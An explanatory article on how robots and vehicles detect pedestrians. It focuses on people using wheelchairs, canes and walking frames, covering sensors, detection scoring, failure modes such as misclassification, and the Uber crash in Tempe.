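# Detecting pedestrians and wheelchair users from robots and vehicles: why people with mobility aids are harder to detect safely

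## People who use mobility aids, and how a machine detects a person

Person detection means finding people in the data from a camera or another sensor and reporting where they are. Delivery robots, hospital robots, driver-assistance systems and driverless cars all depend on it, because a machine can only brake for or steer around someone it has detected. Most research on person detection concerns people who walk unaided. Fewer studies have tested how well the same methods work for people who use wheelchairs, crutches, canes or walking frames, and their results conflict. Wheelchair users are the group that detectors miss most often in some tests and find most easily in others.

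### Who the people are

In traffic safety, a vulnerable road user is a person in traffic without a vehicle body around them. Every official definition includes pedestrians and cyclists, but people with mobility aids are a less settled case. The EU's vehicle safety regulation (European Union, 2022) covers "non-motorised road users" and users of powered two-wheelers. Someone in a manual wheelchair fits that wording. A powered wheelchair has a motor and more than two wheels, so its user fits only under a generous reading. The EU's directive on intelligent transport systems (European Union, 2018) avoids the problem by also naming persons with disabilities or reduced mobility in its definition. EGUM, the EU's expert group on urban mobility, wants a better definition that includes light electric mobility and micromobility devices.

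The British standards body BSI has already revised its own definition of vulnerable road users. Its 2022 vocabulary for automated vehicles defined them as non-motorised road users, yet gave motorcyclists and mobility scooter users as examples, even though both use motorised vehicles. BSI's *vulnerable road user* (2023) instead covers anyone at higher risk because they have less crash protection than people inside protective bodywork. In the United States, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) explicitly names people who use wheelchairs. The ANSI definitions for classifying American crashes count a wheelchair as a "personal conveyance", along with skateboards and baby carriages, which makes the person in the wheelchair a pedestrian.

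A mobility aid is equipment that helps a person move. The main kinds are manual wheelchairs, which the user propels by hand or a companion pushes; powered wheelchairs; mobility scooters, which are motorised seats with handlebars; crutches; canes; and walking frames, with or without wheels, which American sources call walkers. These terms overlap between sources. The World Health Organization's *Wheelchair provision guidelines* (2023) count scooters and tricycles as wheelchairs, and estimate that about 80 million people, 1 per cent of the world's population, are likely to need a wheelchair. Many of these people do not have one.

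For actual use, a good current source for one country is the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Travel Patterns of American Adults with Disabilities* (2026), which draws on a 2022 household survey. An estimated 18.6 million Americans aged five and over, 6.1 per cent, reported a condition that makes it difficult to travel outside the home. Nearly half of them (49.3 per cent) used at least one device:

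| Device | Share of people with a travel-limiting disability | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Cane or walking stick | 28.9% | 5.4 million |
| Walking frame or crutches | 20.1% | 3.7 million |
| Manual wheelchair or scooter | 9.4% | 1.7 million |
| Motorised wheelchair or scooter | 8.8% | 1.6 million |

The rows overlap because one person may own several devices. The survey leaves out nursing homes, and it counts crutches and walking frames together. An earlier survey of Americans aged 50 and over counted them separately. The CDC, the US public health agency, found that 0.7 per cent used crutches in 2014 and 2015, compared with 3.5 per cent who used a wheelchair or scooter.

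So canes and frames are far more common than wheelchairs, but Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accessibility for Whom?* that research on getting around with a disability has concentrated on wheelchair users. The groups move through a street differently. A missing kerb ramp can stop a wheelchair or scooter user but be a minor nuisance to someone with a cane. People with disabilities also go out less. In the 2022 survey, those aged 65 and over made 1.1 trips a day, compared with 2.0 for people of the same age without a disability. A car that records ordinary streets will therefore probably come across mobility aids even less often than the population figures suggest.

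Wheelchair users also don't all look the same. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), a collection of outdoor video from Montréal, uses nine categories of pedestrian, five of which involve wheelchairs. One is for a person alone in a wheelchair, and another is for a person pushing an empty one. The other three cover a person pushing someone in a wheelchair, with one label for the pair and one for each person.

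### From one frame to the brake

Robots and vehicles carry different mixtures of sensors, and each kind records something different about a person:

- A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches each pixel, with no direct measure of distance.
- A depth camera produces an image whose pixels hold distance, usually over a range of some metres.
- A 2D lidar sweeps a laser through one horizontal plane and returns a single line of distances, so on a low robot it may register only legs or wheels.
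- A 3D lidar does this in many planes and returns a cloud of points in space.
- A radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, but gives only a coarse outline.
- A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, which works in darkness.

If a car with a camera is travelling at 50 km/h (about 14 metres per second) and a person in a wheelchair is crossing 30 metres ahead, the car will reach the crossing point in roughly two seconds.

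The detector turns each camera frame into a list of candidate boxes. Each box has a position, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list can contain hundreds of boxes, with several around the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression therefore keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap strongly and deletes the rest. When two people stand very close together, this step can also delete the only box around one of them.

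Boxes that score above a confidence threshold then become the detector's predictions. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes this threshold as a configuration parameter, and the engineers who deploy the system set it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the wheelchair user's box scores 0.4, the usual pipeline discards that box, even though the detector responded to the person.

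A tracker then links the surviving boxes from frame to frame into one path per person, and it can bridge a gap of a few frames. Some trackers, such as ByteTrack, also use low-scoring boxes to extend an existing path, but they still need a confident box to start one. Liu and colleagues ran three trackers on their detectors' output and found only small differences among the trackers.

A prediction module uses the person's path so far to estimate where they will be over the next few seconds. A planner compares this estimate with the vehicle's own course to determine whether to brake, steer or continue. In an ordinary car, the last step may be automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes without driver input when it predicts a collision. A mobile robot follows the same steps while moving more slowly, and usually responds by stopping or taking another route.

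Detection and tracking take time. *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a hardware review, gives a few milliseconds as the tolerable delay between capturing a frame and completing the detections. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) needed 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame to run YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, on a laptop. At 50 km/h a car travels more than two metres in that time. Vehicle computers are faster, but the tracker often needs several frames to confirm a path, and every frame in which the detector misses the person uses up part of the two seconds.

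### How a detector learns

Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They learn what a person looks like from labeled images rather than from rules written by developers. Developers collect the images and pay annotators to draw a box around every object of interest and assign it a class. These labels are called the ground truth. During training, the network processes an image and proposes boxes, and a formula measures how far the proposals are from the labels in position and class. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over the whole collection many times.

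Liu and colleagues labelled more than 28,000 images. They labelled every hundredth frame by hand, used software to draw the boxes in between along straight lines, and then corrected the result frame by frame. They started with networks that other groups had already trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and trained them further on the mobility-aid images for up to 50 passes. This is normal practice, but it means that what the earlier training images did or did not contain also affects the detector.

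The error formula adds up the errors on all labelled objects, so common kinds of object affect the total most. A network that detects thousands of walking pedestrians well but a handful of wheelchair users badly still has a low total error.

### How researchers score a detector

To test the trained network, researchers run it on images it has not met before and compare its boxes with the ground truth. They need a rule for when a box counts as correct, and the usual one is intersection over union:

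IoU = (area that both boxes cover) ÷ (area that at least one of them covers)

Suppose an annotator draws a box 100 pixels wide and 120 high around a person and their wheelchair, and the detector's box, 80 by 100, lies inside it. The overlap is 8,000 pixels and the combined area is 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 divided by 12,000, or about 0.67. If the minimum IoU for a match is 0.5, the detector has found the person, but if it is 0.75, the same box counts as a false alarm and the person counts as missed.

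Intersection over union (IoU) suits images better than sparse lidar points, because it becomes unstable when the laser hits only part of an object. For this reason, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) matched boxes by the distance between their centres in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection*, which used two 3D lidars mounted on a bicycle in Munich.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, set out the rest of the standard procedure. Each labelled person can match only one box, the one with the highest score. A matched box is a true positive (TP). A box that matches nobody is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A person without a box is a false negative (FN), or missed detection. From these counts follow:

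- Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of the detector's boxes that are right.
- Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of the people present that the detector finds.
- Miss rate = 1 − recall.

Now imagine a test with five people in it. The detector returns six boxes. In order of confidence they score 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.80 (correct), 0.60 (a signpost), 0.40 (correct, a wheelchair user) and 0.20 (a shadow). The fifth person gets no box at all. What the detector achieves depends on where the engineers put the threshold:

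| Threshold | People found | False alarms | People missed | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% | 20% |

Average precision (AP) condenses all the possible thresholds into one number. One goes down the list of boxes and, each time recall rises, multiplies the rise by the precision at that point. Then one adds up the products:

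AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here R and P are the recall and precision after the n-th box. In the example, recall rises by 0.2 at each of the four correct boxes, where precision is 1, 1, 1 and 0.8. So AP = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.76.

Researchers compute AP separately for each class, then average over the classes to get mAP. Many also follow the COCO convention of averaging over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. On the Montréal test images, the detector YOLOX scored 69.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.5, 61.9 at 0.75, and 49.5 on the ten-threshold average. Because the score varies this much, two studies' results are comparable only if both used the same thresholds, and ideally the same images.

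### Why AP is not a miss rate

Raising the threshold can only remove boxes. Some of those boxes contain signposts or shadows and others contain people, so false alarms fall, while misses rise or at best stay the same. A threshold near zero is impractical because a car that brakes for every shadow endangers the traffic behind it, and a robot that does so never reaches its destination.

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how serious each error is. Taylor and colleagues express this as λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it adds 1 − p expected false alarms, and dropping it adds p expected misses, which are as bad as λp false alarms. The box is therefore worth keeping when p is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ). A user who weighs both errors equally (λ = 1) keeps boxes that are at least 50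 per cent likely to be real, while one who would accept ten false alarms to avoid a miss (λ = 10) keeps those above about 9 per cent. The rule requires calibrated probabilities, and a detector's raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated. Finkbeiner and colleagues argue that for pedestrians and cyclists, a miss is worse than a false alarm, so recall matters more than precision.

AP does not reflect the choice of threshold. The detector in the table has an AP of 0.76 in every row, while its miss rate runs from 20 to 60 per cent. If all six confidence scores were halved, the boxes would stay in the same order and AP would still be 0.76, but with the threshold at 0.5 the detector would miss all five people.

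Detectors with equal AP can make quite different errors. Oksuz and colleagues show this with three constructed sets of detections for one photograph, and it also happens with real detectors. On the bicycle data, after further training, two of Finkbeiner and colleagues' detectors had nearly the same pedestrian AP, 69.8 per cent for TransFusion-L and 70.5 for VoxelNeXt. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the family of designs that includes TransFusion-L raised fewer false alarms but missed more pedestrians than VoxelNeXt's family, though the test set was small, with 396 labelled pedestrians. In Montréal, DINO and YOLOX had very different mAP (27.8 and 49.5 per cent) but almost identical average recall (57.5 and 57.4), which is calculated with practically no confidence threshold. This suggests that DINO's low mAP came more from wrong boxes with high confidence than from people it could not find.

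Road conditions also affect the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Taylor and colleagues used YOLOv8x unchanged and looked for the threshold that would hold misses to 20 per cent, counting vehicles, two-wheelers and people together. In photographs of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, holding misses to that level meant accepting 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night it meant accepting 43 to 117, too many for any vehicle to act on. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. However low the threshold, 11 to 18 per cent of the objects never got a matching box.

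AP also gives the same weight to missing a person in the vehicle's path as to missing one far away on the pavement. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety-oriented score, criticises AP and mAP for ignoring factors such as an object's speed.

Oksuz and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each class, because detectors are more confident about some classes than about others. This helps wheelchair users only if they have their own class. If they are labelled as pedestrians, they share one threshold and one score with all other pedestrians. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair and the detector misses every one of them, its recall for pedestrians drops by only one percentage point.

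## What it means to miss a person

A standard test counts every person in an image as either found or missed. That is too coarse to explain why a vehicle hit someone. The detector may have found the person a second too late, or located the person correctly but labeled them a bicycle. Sometimes the detection is correct and a later step fails.

### Five failures

It helps to keep five failures apart:

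- No detection: the detector returns no box around the person, or only a box that scores below the threshold.
- Late detection: the detector finds the person, but only when the vehicle has too little room left to react.
- Wrong class: a box in the right place carries the wrong label.
- Wrong grouping: one person comes out as two objects, or two people come out as one.
- Wrong forecast: the position and class are right, but the vehicle's software predicts that the person will go somewhere else.

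Two detectors can have the same recall even if one detects a person much later than the other. Suppose a person is in view for four seconds and the camera takes 20 frames a second. Detector A misses the person in the first 40 frames and detects them in the last 40. Detector B misses them in every other frame. Both have a recall of 50 per cent, but a tracker can bridge gaps of one frame, so B gives the vehicle almost four seconds of warning and A gives it two. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 28 metres in the extra time.

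A vehicle can also stop detecting a person it has already detected. In May 2025 an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, though it did not touch the rider. Zoox reported in a recall notice to the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), that a stationary or barely moving vehicle could stop detecting someone lying right next to it. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

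Wrong grouping is a particular risk when software joins neighbouring measurements into objects without knowing what the objects are. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a robot arm whose software divides the space around it into small cubes and treats adjoining occupied cubes as one object. The developers warn the AI model controlling the arm that this step can merge touching objects or split one object in two. Similar software on a street could easily merge a wheelchair user with a companion holding the wheelchair's handles.

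Zoox has also recalled software because of a wrong prediction. In April 2025, one of its robotaxis in Las Vegas was approaching a car that had crept out of a driveway. The software predicted with too much confidence that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and planned its path accordingly. The car stopped instead, and the two collided without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox describes a fault in prediction, which a detection test would not have revealed.

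### Three hard cases

People with mobility aids often produce errors that fit more than one of these descriptions.

If a detector reports a wheelchair user as a cyclist, a test with separate classes counts two errors, a missed wheelchair user and a false alarm for a cyclist. On the road the mistake may be harmless, since a car should brake for either, but it can also lead the car to predict the person's movement wrongly. Cyclists mostly ride along a lane, while a wheelchair user in the road is often crossing it, and some powered wheelchairs can turn on the spot.

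When a companion pushes a wheelchair and the detector reports only the companion, the risk depends largely on what the bounding box covers. If it surrounds both people, the car will probably leave enough room, even though its software counts only one person. If it covers only the companion, it leaves out the seated person, who is in front and enters the car's lane first at a crossing. A test that labels both people would record 50 per cent recall for this pair, while a test that labels only the companion would record no error.

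The software may also report a person as an unknown obstacle. Whether this counts as a miss depends on how the rest of the software handles unknown obstacles. It may brake for them, or it may treat them as stationary and ignore them until they are directly in front of the car.

### Partial credit for a wrong class

Some researchers argue that a wrong class is much better than no detection. If a detector reports a child as an adult, the planner still has an object to avoid and the tracker still has a path to follow. If it misses the child, they have neither. Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) state this preference in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* and base a score on it, called hierarchical average precision. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) extend the work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* and also rank the mistakes, treating confusion of a child with an adult as less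 serious than confusion of a child with a car.

The score uses a tree of classes, which both papers take from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. In this tree, "adult" and "child" fall under "pedestrian", "car" and "bicycle" fall under "vehicle", and everything falls under "object". The distance between two classes is the number of steps up the tree to their lowest common ancestor (LCA). The distance between adult and child is 1, and between child and car it is 2.

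To score one class, say "child", the program takes all the boxes that the detector labelled "child" and sorts them in one of three ways:

- At LCA = 0, boxes on children are correct and all others are false alarms. This is ordinary average precision.
- At LCA = 1, the program ignores boxes that fall on a sibling class such as "adult". They count neither for nor against the detector.
- At LCA = 2, it ignores boxes that fall on any other labelled object. Only boxes that match no labelled object remain false alarms.

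The program matches boxes by centre distance and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

Here is an invented example for people with mobility aids. Imagine that the tree has a class "wheelchair user" under "pedestrian", and that four wheelchair users appear in the test. The detector returns six boxes with that label:

| Confidence | What the box falls on | LCA = 0 | LCA = 1 | LCA = 2 |
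|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wheelchair user | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.8 | Walking adult | False alarm | Ignored | Ignored |
| 0.7 | Wheelchair user | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.6 | Bicycle | False alarm | False alarm | Ignored |
| 0.5 | Wheelchair user | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 0.4 | Empty pavement | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

Each correct box raises recall by 0.25, so the average precision at each level is:

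- LCA = 0: 0.25 × (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) ≈ 0.57
- LCA = 1: 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 3/4) ≈ 0.69
- LCA = 2: 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.75

The detector drew a box around the fourth wheelchair user but labelled it "adult". The wheelchair-user score counts only boxes labelled "wheelchair user", so it cannot exceed 0.75 at any level. In the calculation for "adult", the same box is a false alarm at LCA = 0 and is left out at the other two levels. If the detector had returned no box for this person, its scores would be the same at LCA = 1 and LCA = 2, and its "adult" score would be slightly better at LCA = 0.

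So the score does not reward what its inventors say they prefer. A box with the wrong class no longer counts as a false alarm, but the person still counts as missed in their own class. Ma and colleagues' results show the same limit. One standard lidar detector scored 0.1 per cent for children at all three levels. When they combined an improved version of it with a camera detector, the score for children rose from 32.1 at LCA = 0 to 44.7 at LCA = 1, and then barely changed. Ma and colleagues read such jumps as a sign that detectors often find rare objects but confuse them with sibling classes. However, the jump directly measures only how many boxes labelled "child" fell on adults and other siblings. To learn how many children were found at all, one would have to count the share of children with a matching box, whatever its label. The same count for wheelchair users would separate those whom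 a detector mislabels from those it does not find.

Ma and colleagues also concede that detection scores leave out tracking, forecasting and planning, which determine whether a misclassification causes harm.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 71 km/h with a human operator behind the wheel. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs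 the events.

Uber's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The class then influenced the forecast in several ways:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane.
- The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. If the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions.
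- An "other" object got no goal. The software assumed that it stood still, and did not treat it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from the person's speed, provided that it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The woman's movement across the road therefore dropped out of the calculation every time her class changed:

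| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, because the class was new |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
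| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, because the class was new |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

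Even then the car did not brake. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second pause in which the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over. After the pause, the hardest braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had programmed the software not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for most of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The car had already slowed somewhat, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

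In terms of the five failures, the wrong class led to a wrong forecast, which turned an early detection into a late one. The system detected the woman for more than four seconds but did not brake for her until it was too late to matter. The outcome would probably have been the same if the sensors had not registered her at all.

Misclassification was only one of the causes. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, the state's oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The case is still an unusually clear test of whether a wrong class is better than none, because the log records what the software did with each class.

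Volvo later simulated how its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever the car drove itself, would have responded. Volvo's system would have detected the woman only at 50 metres, less than half the distance at which Uber's did, but it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but they still suggest that braking after a late detection is safer than detecting a pedestrian earlier and not braking.

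Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross between junctions, and no longer paused before braking. It started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. It also classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, so the simulation cannot show whether keeping the earlier positions would have saved her if the class had still been wrong.

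A person crossing a road in a wheelchair, or pushing one, is a similar combination of a human body and wheels. If a detector switches between labelling them "pedestrian" and "bicycle", the harm depends on whether the software keeps its record of their speed and direction each time the label changes. Average precision, with or without the hierarchy, does not measure this. It is calculated from individual boxes, so a label that changes ten times can score the same as one that changes once.

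### Detecting obstacles of any class

Engineers have responded by trying to detect anything solid, whatever it is. *LOC* (2025), a paper on mapping the space around a car, argues that detecting unknown kinds of object matters more for driving than classifying objects in detail. Most vehicles that follow this idea keep their ordinary detector and add a second method alongside it.

*A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a research car that uses lidar to detect objects, including ones its trained detector does not recognize. The detector first looks for the classes it knows. A separate program removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters, so that anything that sticks up from the road becomes an object. The software then compares the clusters with the detections. A cluster that matches a detection is given that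 detection's class, and one without a match becomes an "unknown object".

Uber's software also had a category for unknown objects. Unlike Uber's software, the research car's has a tracker for them, which estimates their speed and direction from one frame to the next, so it doesn't have to assume that they stand still. However, it uses a separate tracker for each class. Unless the software passes an object's path from one tracker to the next, an object that changes class will lose its history, as happened in Tempe.

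A second approach, the occupancy network, divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and predicts which ones contain something, without using bounding boxes. The survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that this lets a vehicle reason about space without object classes, but that precision remains a problem in cluttered or moving scenes.

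Among companies with vehicles on the road, Zoox has described its extra layer of collision checking in the most detail. According to Zoox's own text, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), this layer uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the path planned by the main software is safe and decide whether to intervene. It can veto the main system's plan (The Next Web, 2026). According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer*, the layer uses raw sensor data and a mixture of geometric methods and deep learning to watch for obstacles along the intended path. This second check helps when the main detector makes a mistake, but not when the vehicle's sensors fail to record something, because both systems rely on those sensors.

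These methods solve much of the problem in the three hard cases. A wheelchair user takes up the same space whether the detector labels them "pedestrian", "cyclist" or nothing. A seated person the detector misses still fills cells or forms part of a cluster, so the car can avoid both people without detecting them separately. Developers also don't need training images of every type of wheelchair and walking frame.

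Thin objects are still hard to detect. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected the object or how it responded, so the system may have detected some of the barriers well enough. But a chain across a driveway returns few laser points, and so do a crutch, a cane and the footrest of a wheelchair. Footrests are also close to the ground, so software that removes the road surface from the laser data may remove them too.

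Results from camera-based occupancy networks support this. On nuScenes, *OmniNWM* (2025) reached an intersection over union of 53.1 per cent for the drivable surface but only 12.9 per cent for bicycles, though both figures improved on an earlier method's. Cells given the wrong class also count as errors, so the network may have marked many more of the bicycle cells as occupied but misclassified them.

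Methods that learn what an object is in general can still depend on the classes in their training data. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) found that simply removing the class distinctions from an existing 3D detector was ineffective. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise which parts of the occupied space belong to unfamiliar objects. Their method scored 65.5 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. *OccAny* (2026) introduced an occupancy network that works on cameras and cities absent from its training data, but reported that it still performs substantially worse than networks trained with full labels on the same kind of data.

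A car that stops for anything solid also has false alarms, and these can injure people. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports injuries to test drivers from hard braking. In an account published by NHTSA, Zoox describes a collision in San Francisco in April 2024. As a motorcycle approached quickly from behind, the software in a Zoox test car wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the car. Uber built in its one-second pause because of the same worry about false alarms.

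Detecting an obstacle does not guarantee the right response. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, put trained driving programs in unfamiliar situations. Some took no avoiding action even when the obstacle was clearly visible. Several slowed down or prepared to change lanes for harmless objects beside the road, and one carried out a full evasive manoeuvre.

It is also harder to predict where an object will go when the system hasn't classified it. A tracker can project an unknown object's current movement a second or two ahead, which would have been a great improvement in the Tempe crash. But it has little information to use when the object is stationary. Speed alone can't distinguish a wheelchair user waiting at the kerb from a rubbish bin, although the wheelchair user is likely to enter the road.

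How much room a car should leave also depends on whether the object is a person. A car can safely pass a bin with half a metre to spare, but a person may turn, roll backwards or lose their balance, so the car should pass further away and more slowly. If the planner kept that distance from every unknown object, the car would get stuck in any narrow street where bins were out for collection. The planner needs to know whether an object is a person sooner than it needs to know whether that person is a wheelchair user or a cyclist.

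## How posture and equipment change what sensors record

A person in a wheelchair is lower and usually wider than a person on foot, and their legs don't make a walking motion. Canes and crutches hardly change a person's outline. Some of these differences give a sensor less information about the person and some give it more, so there is no simple physical reason why people with mobility aids should be harder to detect.

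### Height in the camera image

In an idealised camera, a person's height in the image follows from their real height and distance:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

The focal length describes how strongly the lens magnifies. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a plausible value for a forward-facing car camera, the formula gives:

| Distance | Standing adult (1.75 m) | Seated wheelchair user (1.3 m) |
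|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 42 pixels | 31 pixels |
| 37 m | 57 pixels | 42 pixels |
| 20 m | 105 pixels | 78 pixels |
| 10 m | 210 pixels | 156 pixels |

The seated person reaches 42 pixels only at about 37 metres, 13 metres closer than the standing adult. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in roughly 0.9 seconds, so a detector that needed 42 pixels to find anyone would find the wheelchair user that much later. Real detectors have no such sharp limit, but they do get worse as people get smaller in the image.

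Height can also determine whether a test counts a person at all. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, point out that researchers usually score the Caltech pedestrian benchmark only on fully visible people taller than 50 pixels. With the camera described above, a 50-pixel minimum would include standing adults up to 42 metres away but seated people only up to 31 metres, so missing a wheelchair user at 35 metres would not lower a detector's score.

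### Width and outline

A wheelchair makes up for much of the lost height. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, cite a floor space of 870 by 1,508 millimetres for the largest powered chairs. Here are the box sizes at 50 metres, assuming that a standing adult is 0.5 metres wide and a manual wheelchair 0.65 metres wide and 1.1 metres long:

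| Person | Box (width × height) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult, from the front | 12 × 42 pixels | about 500 pixels |
| Manual wheelchair, from the front | 16 × 31 pixels | about 490 pixels |
| Manual wheelchair, from the side | 26 × 31 pixels | about 820 pixels |
| Large powered wheelchair, from the front | 21 × 31 pixels | about 650 pixels |
| Large powered wheelchair, from the side | 36 × 31 pixels | about 1,130 pixels |

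A wheelchair user crossing the road is side-on to the car, so they may well fill more of the image than someone walking across. Some of that area is not useful, because the background shows through the spokes and under the seat. The detector must also have learned that this wide shape contains a person.

Wheelchairs are harder to recognise because they vary so much. Transport chairs have small rear wheels and no hand rims, sports chairs have wheels that lean inwards at the top, and powered chairs have battery housings and joysticks. Bags and the users' bodies often cover these parts. Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to tell manual from powered chairs and tested them on 194 photographs. The best network scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall for both types. Strong blur, which removes spokes, hand rims and joystick boxes, reduced this to 0.60 when applied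 to the small images that the network receives. A network could find the person without knowing the type of chair, but distance removes the same fine details, so a detector has to rely mainly on the overall shape when the wheelchair is far away.

### How many laser beams hit the person

A 3D lidar sends out beams at fixed vertical angles, so the number that hit a person depends on the vertical angle the person fills. In degrees, this is about 57.3 × height ÷ distance, or 2.0° for the standing adult and 1.5° for the seated one at 50 metres. Dividing this by the angle between neighbouring beams gives what *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a comparison of roadside lidars, calls the effective beam count. The table takes the spacings for three sensors from that paper and the spacing for the 64-beam sensor from *MODISSA* (2021), which describes a research vehicle with several lidars.

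| Lidar | Vertical spacing | Standing, 50 m | Seated, 50 m | Standing, 20 m | Seated, 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams | 1.98° | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 32 beams | 0.99° | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 64 beams | 0.4° | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| 128 beams | 0.10° (median) | 20 | 15 | 50 | 37 |

These figures are averages over slightly different distances and slopes. At 50 metres, at least one beam of a 16-beam sensor nearly always hits the standing adult, but all 16 pass above or below the seated person about a quarter of the time. The figures for 128 beams are close to a best case, because that sensor's beams are unevenly spaced, with a mean gap of 0.31°.

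The beam count in a lidar sensor's name can be misleading. *MR-LiDAR* also tested an 80-beam sensor, which detected road users about as well as the 128-beam one. The 128-beam sensor's 48 additional beams all pointed above the horizon, where there are no pedestrians.

A wheelchair's width also adds laser points. The 64-beam sensor takes a measurement every 0.18° horizontally, or about every 16 centimetres at 50 metres. At that distance, a standing adult gets roughly 16 laser points. Someone in a manual wheelchair gets about 15 from the front and 26 from the side, minus the pulses that pass between the spokes.

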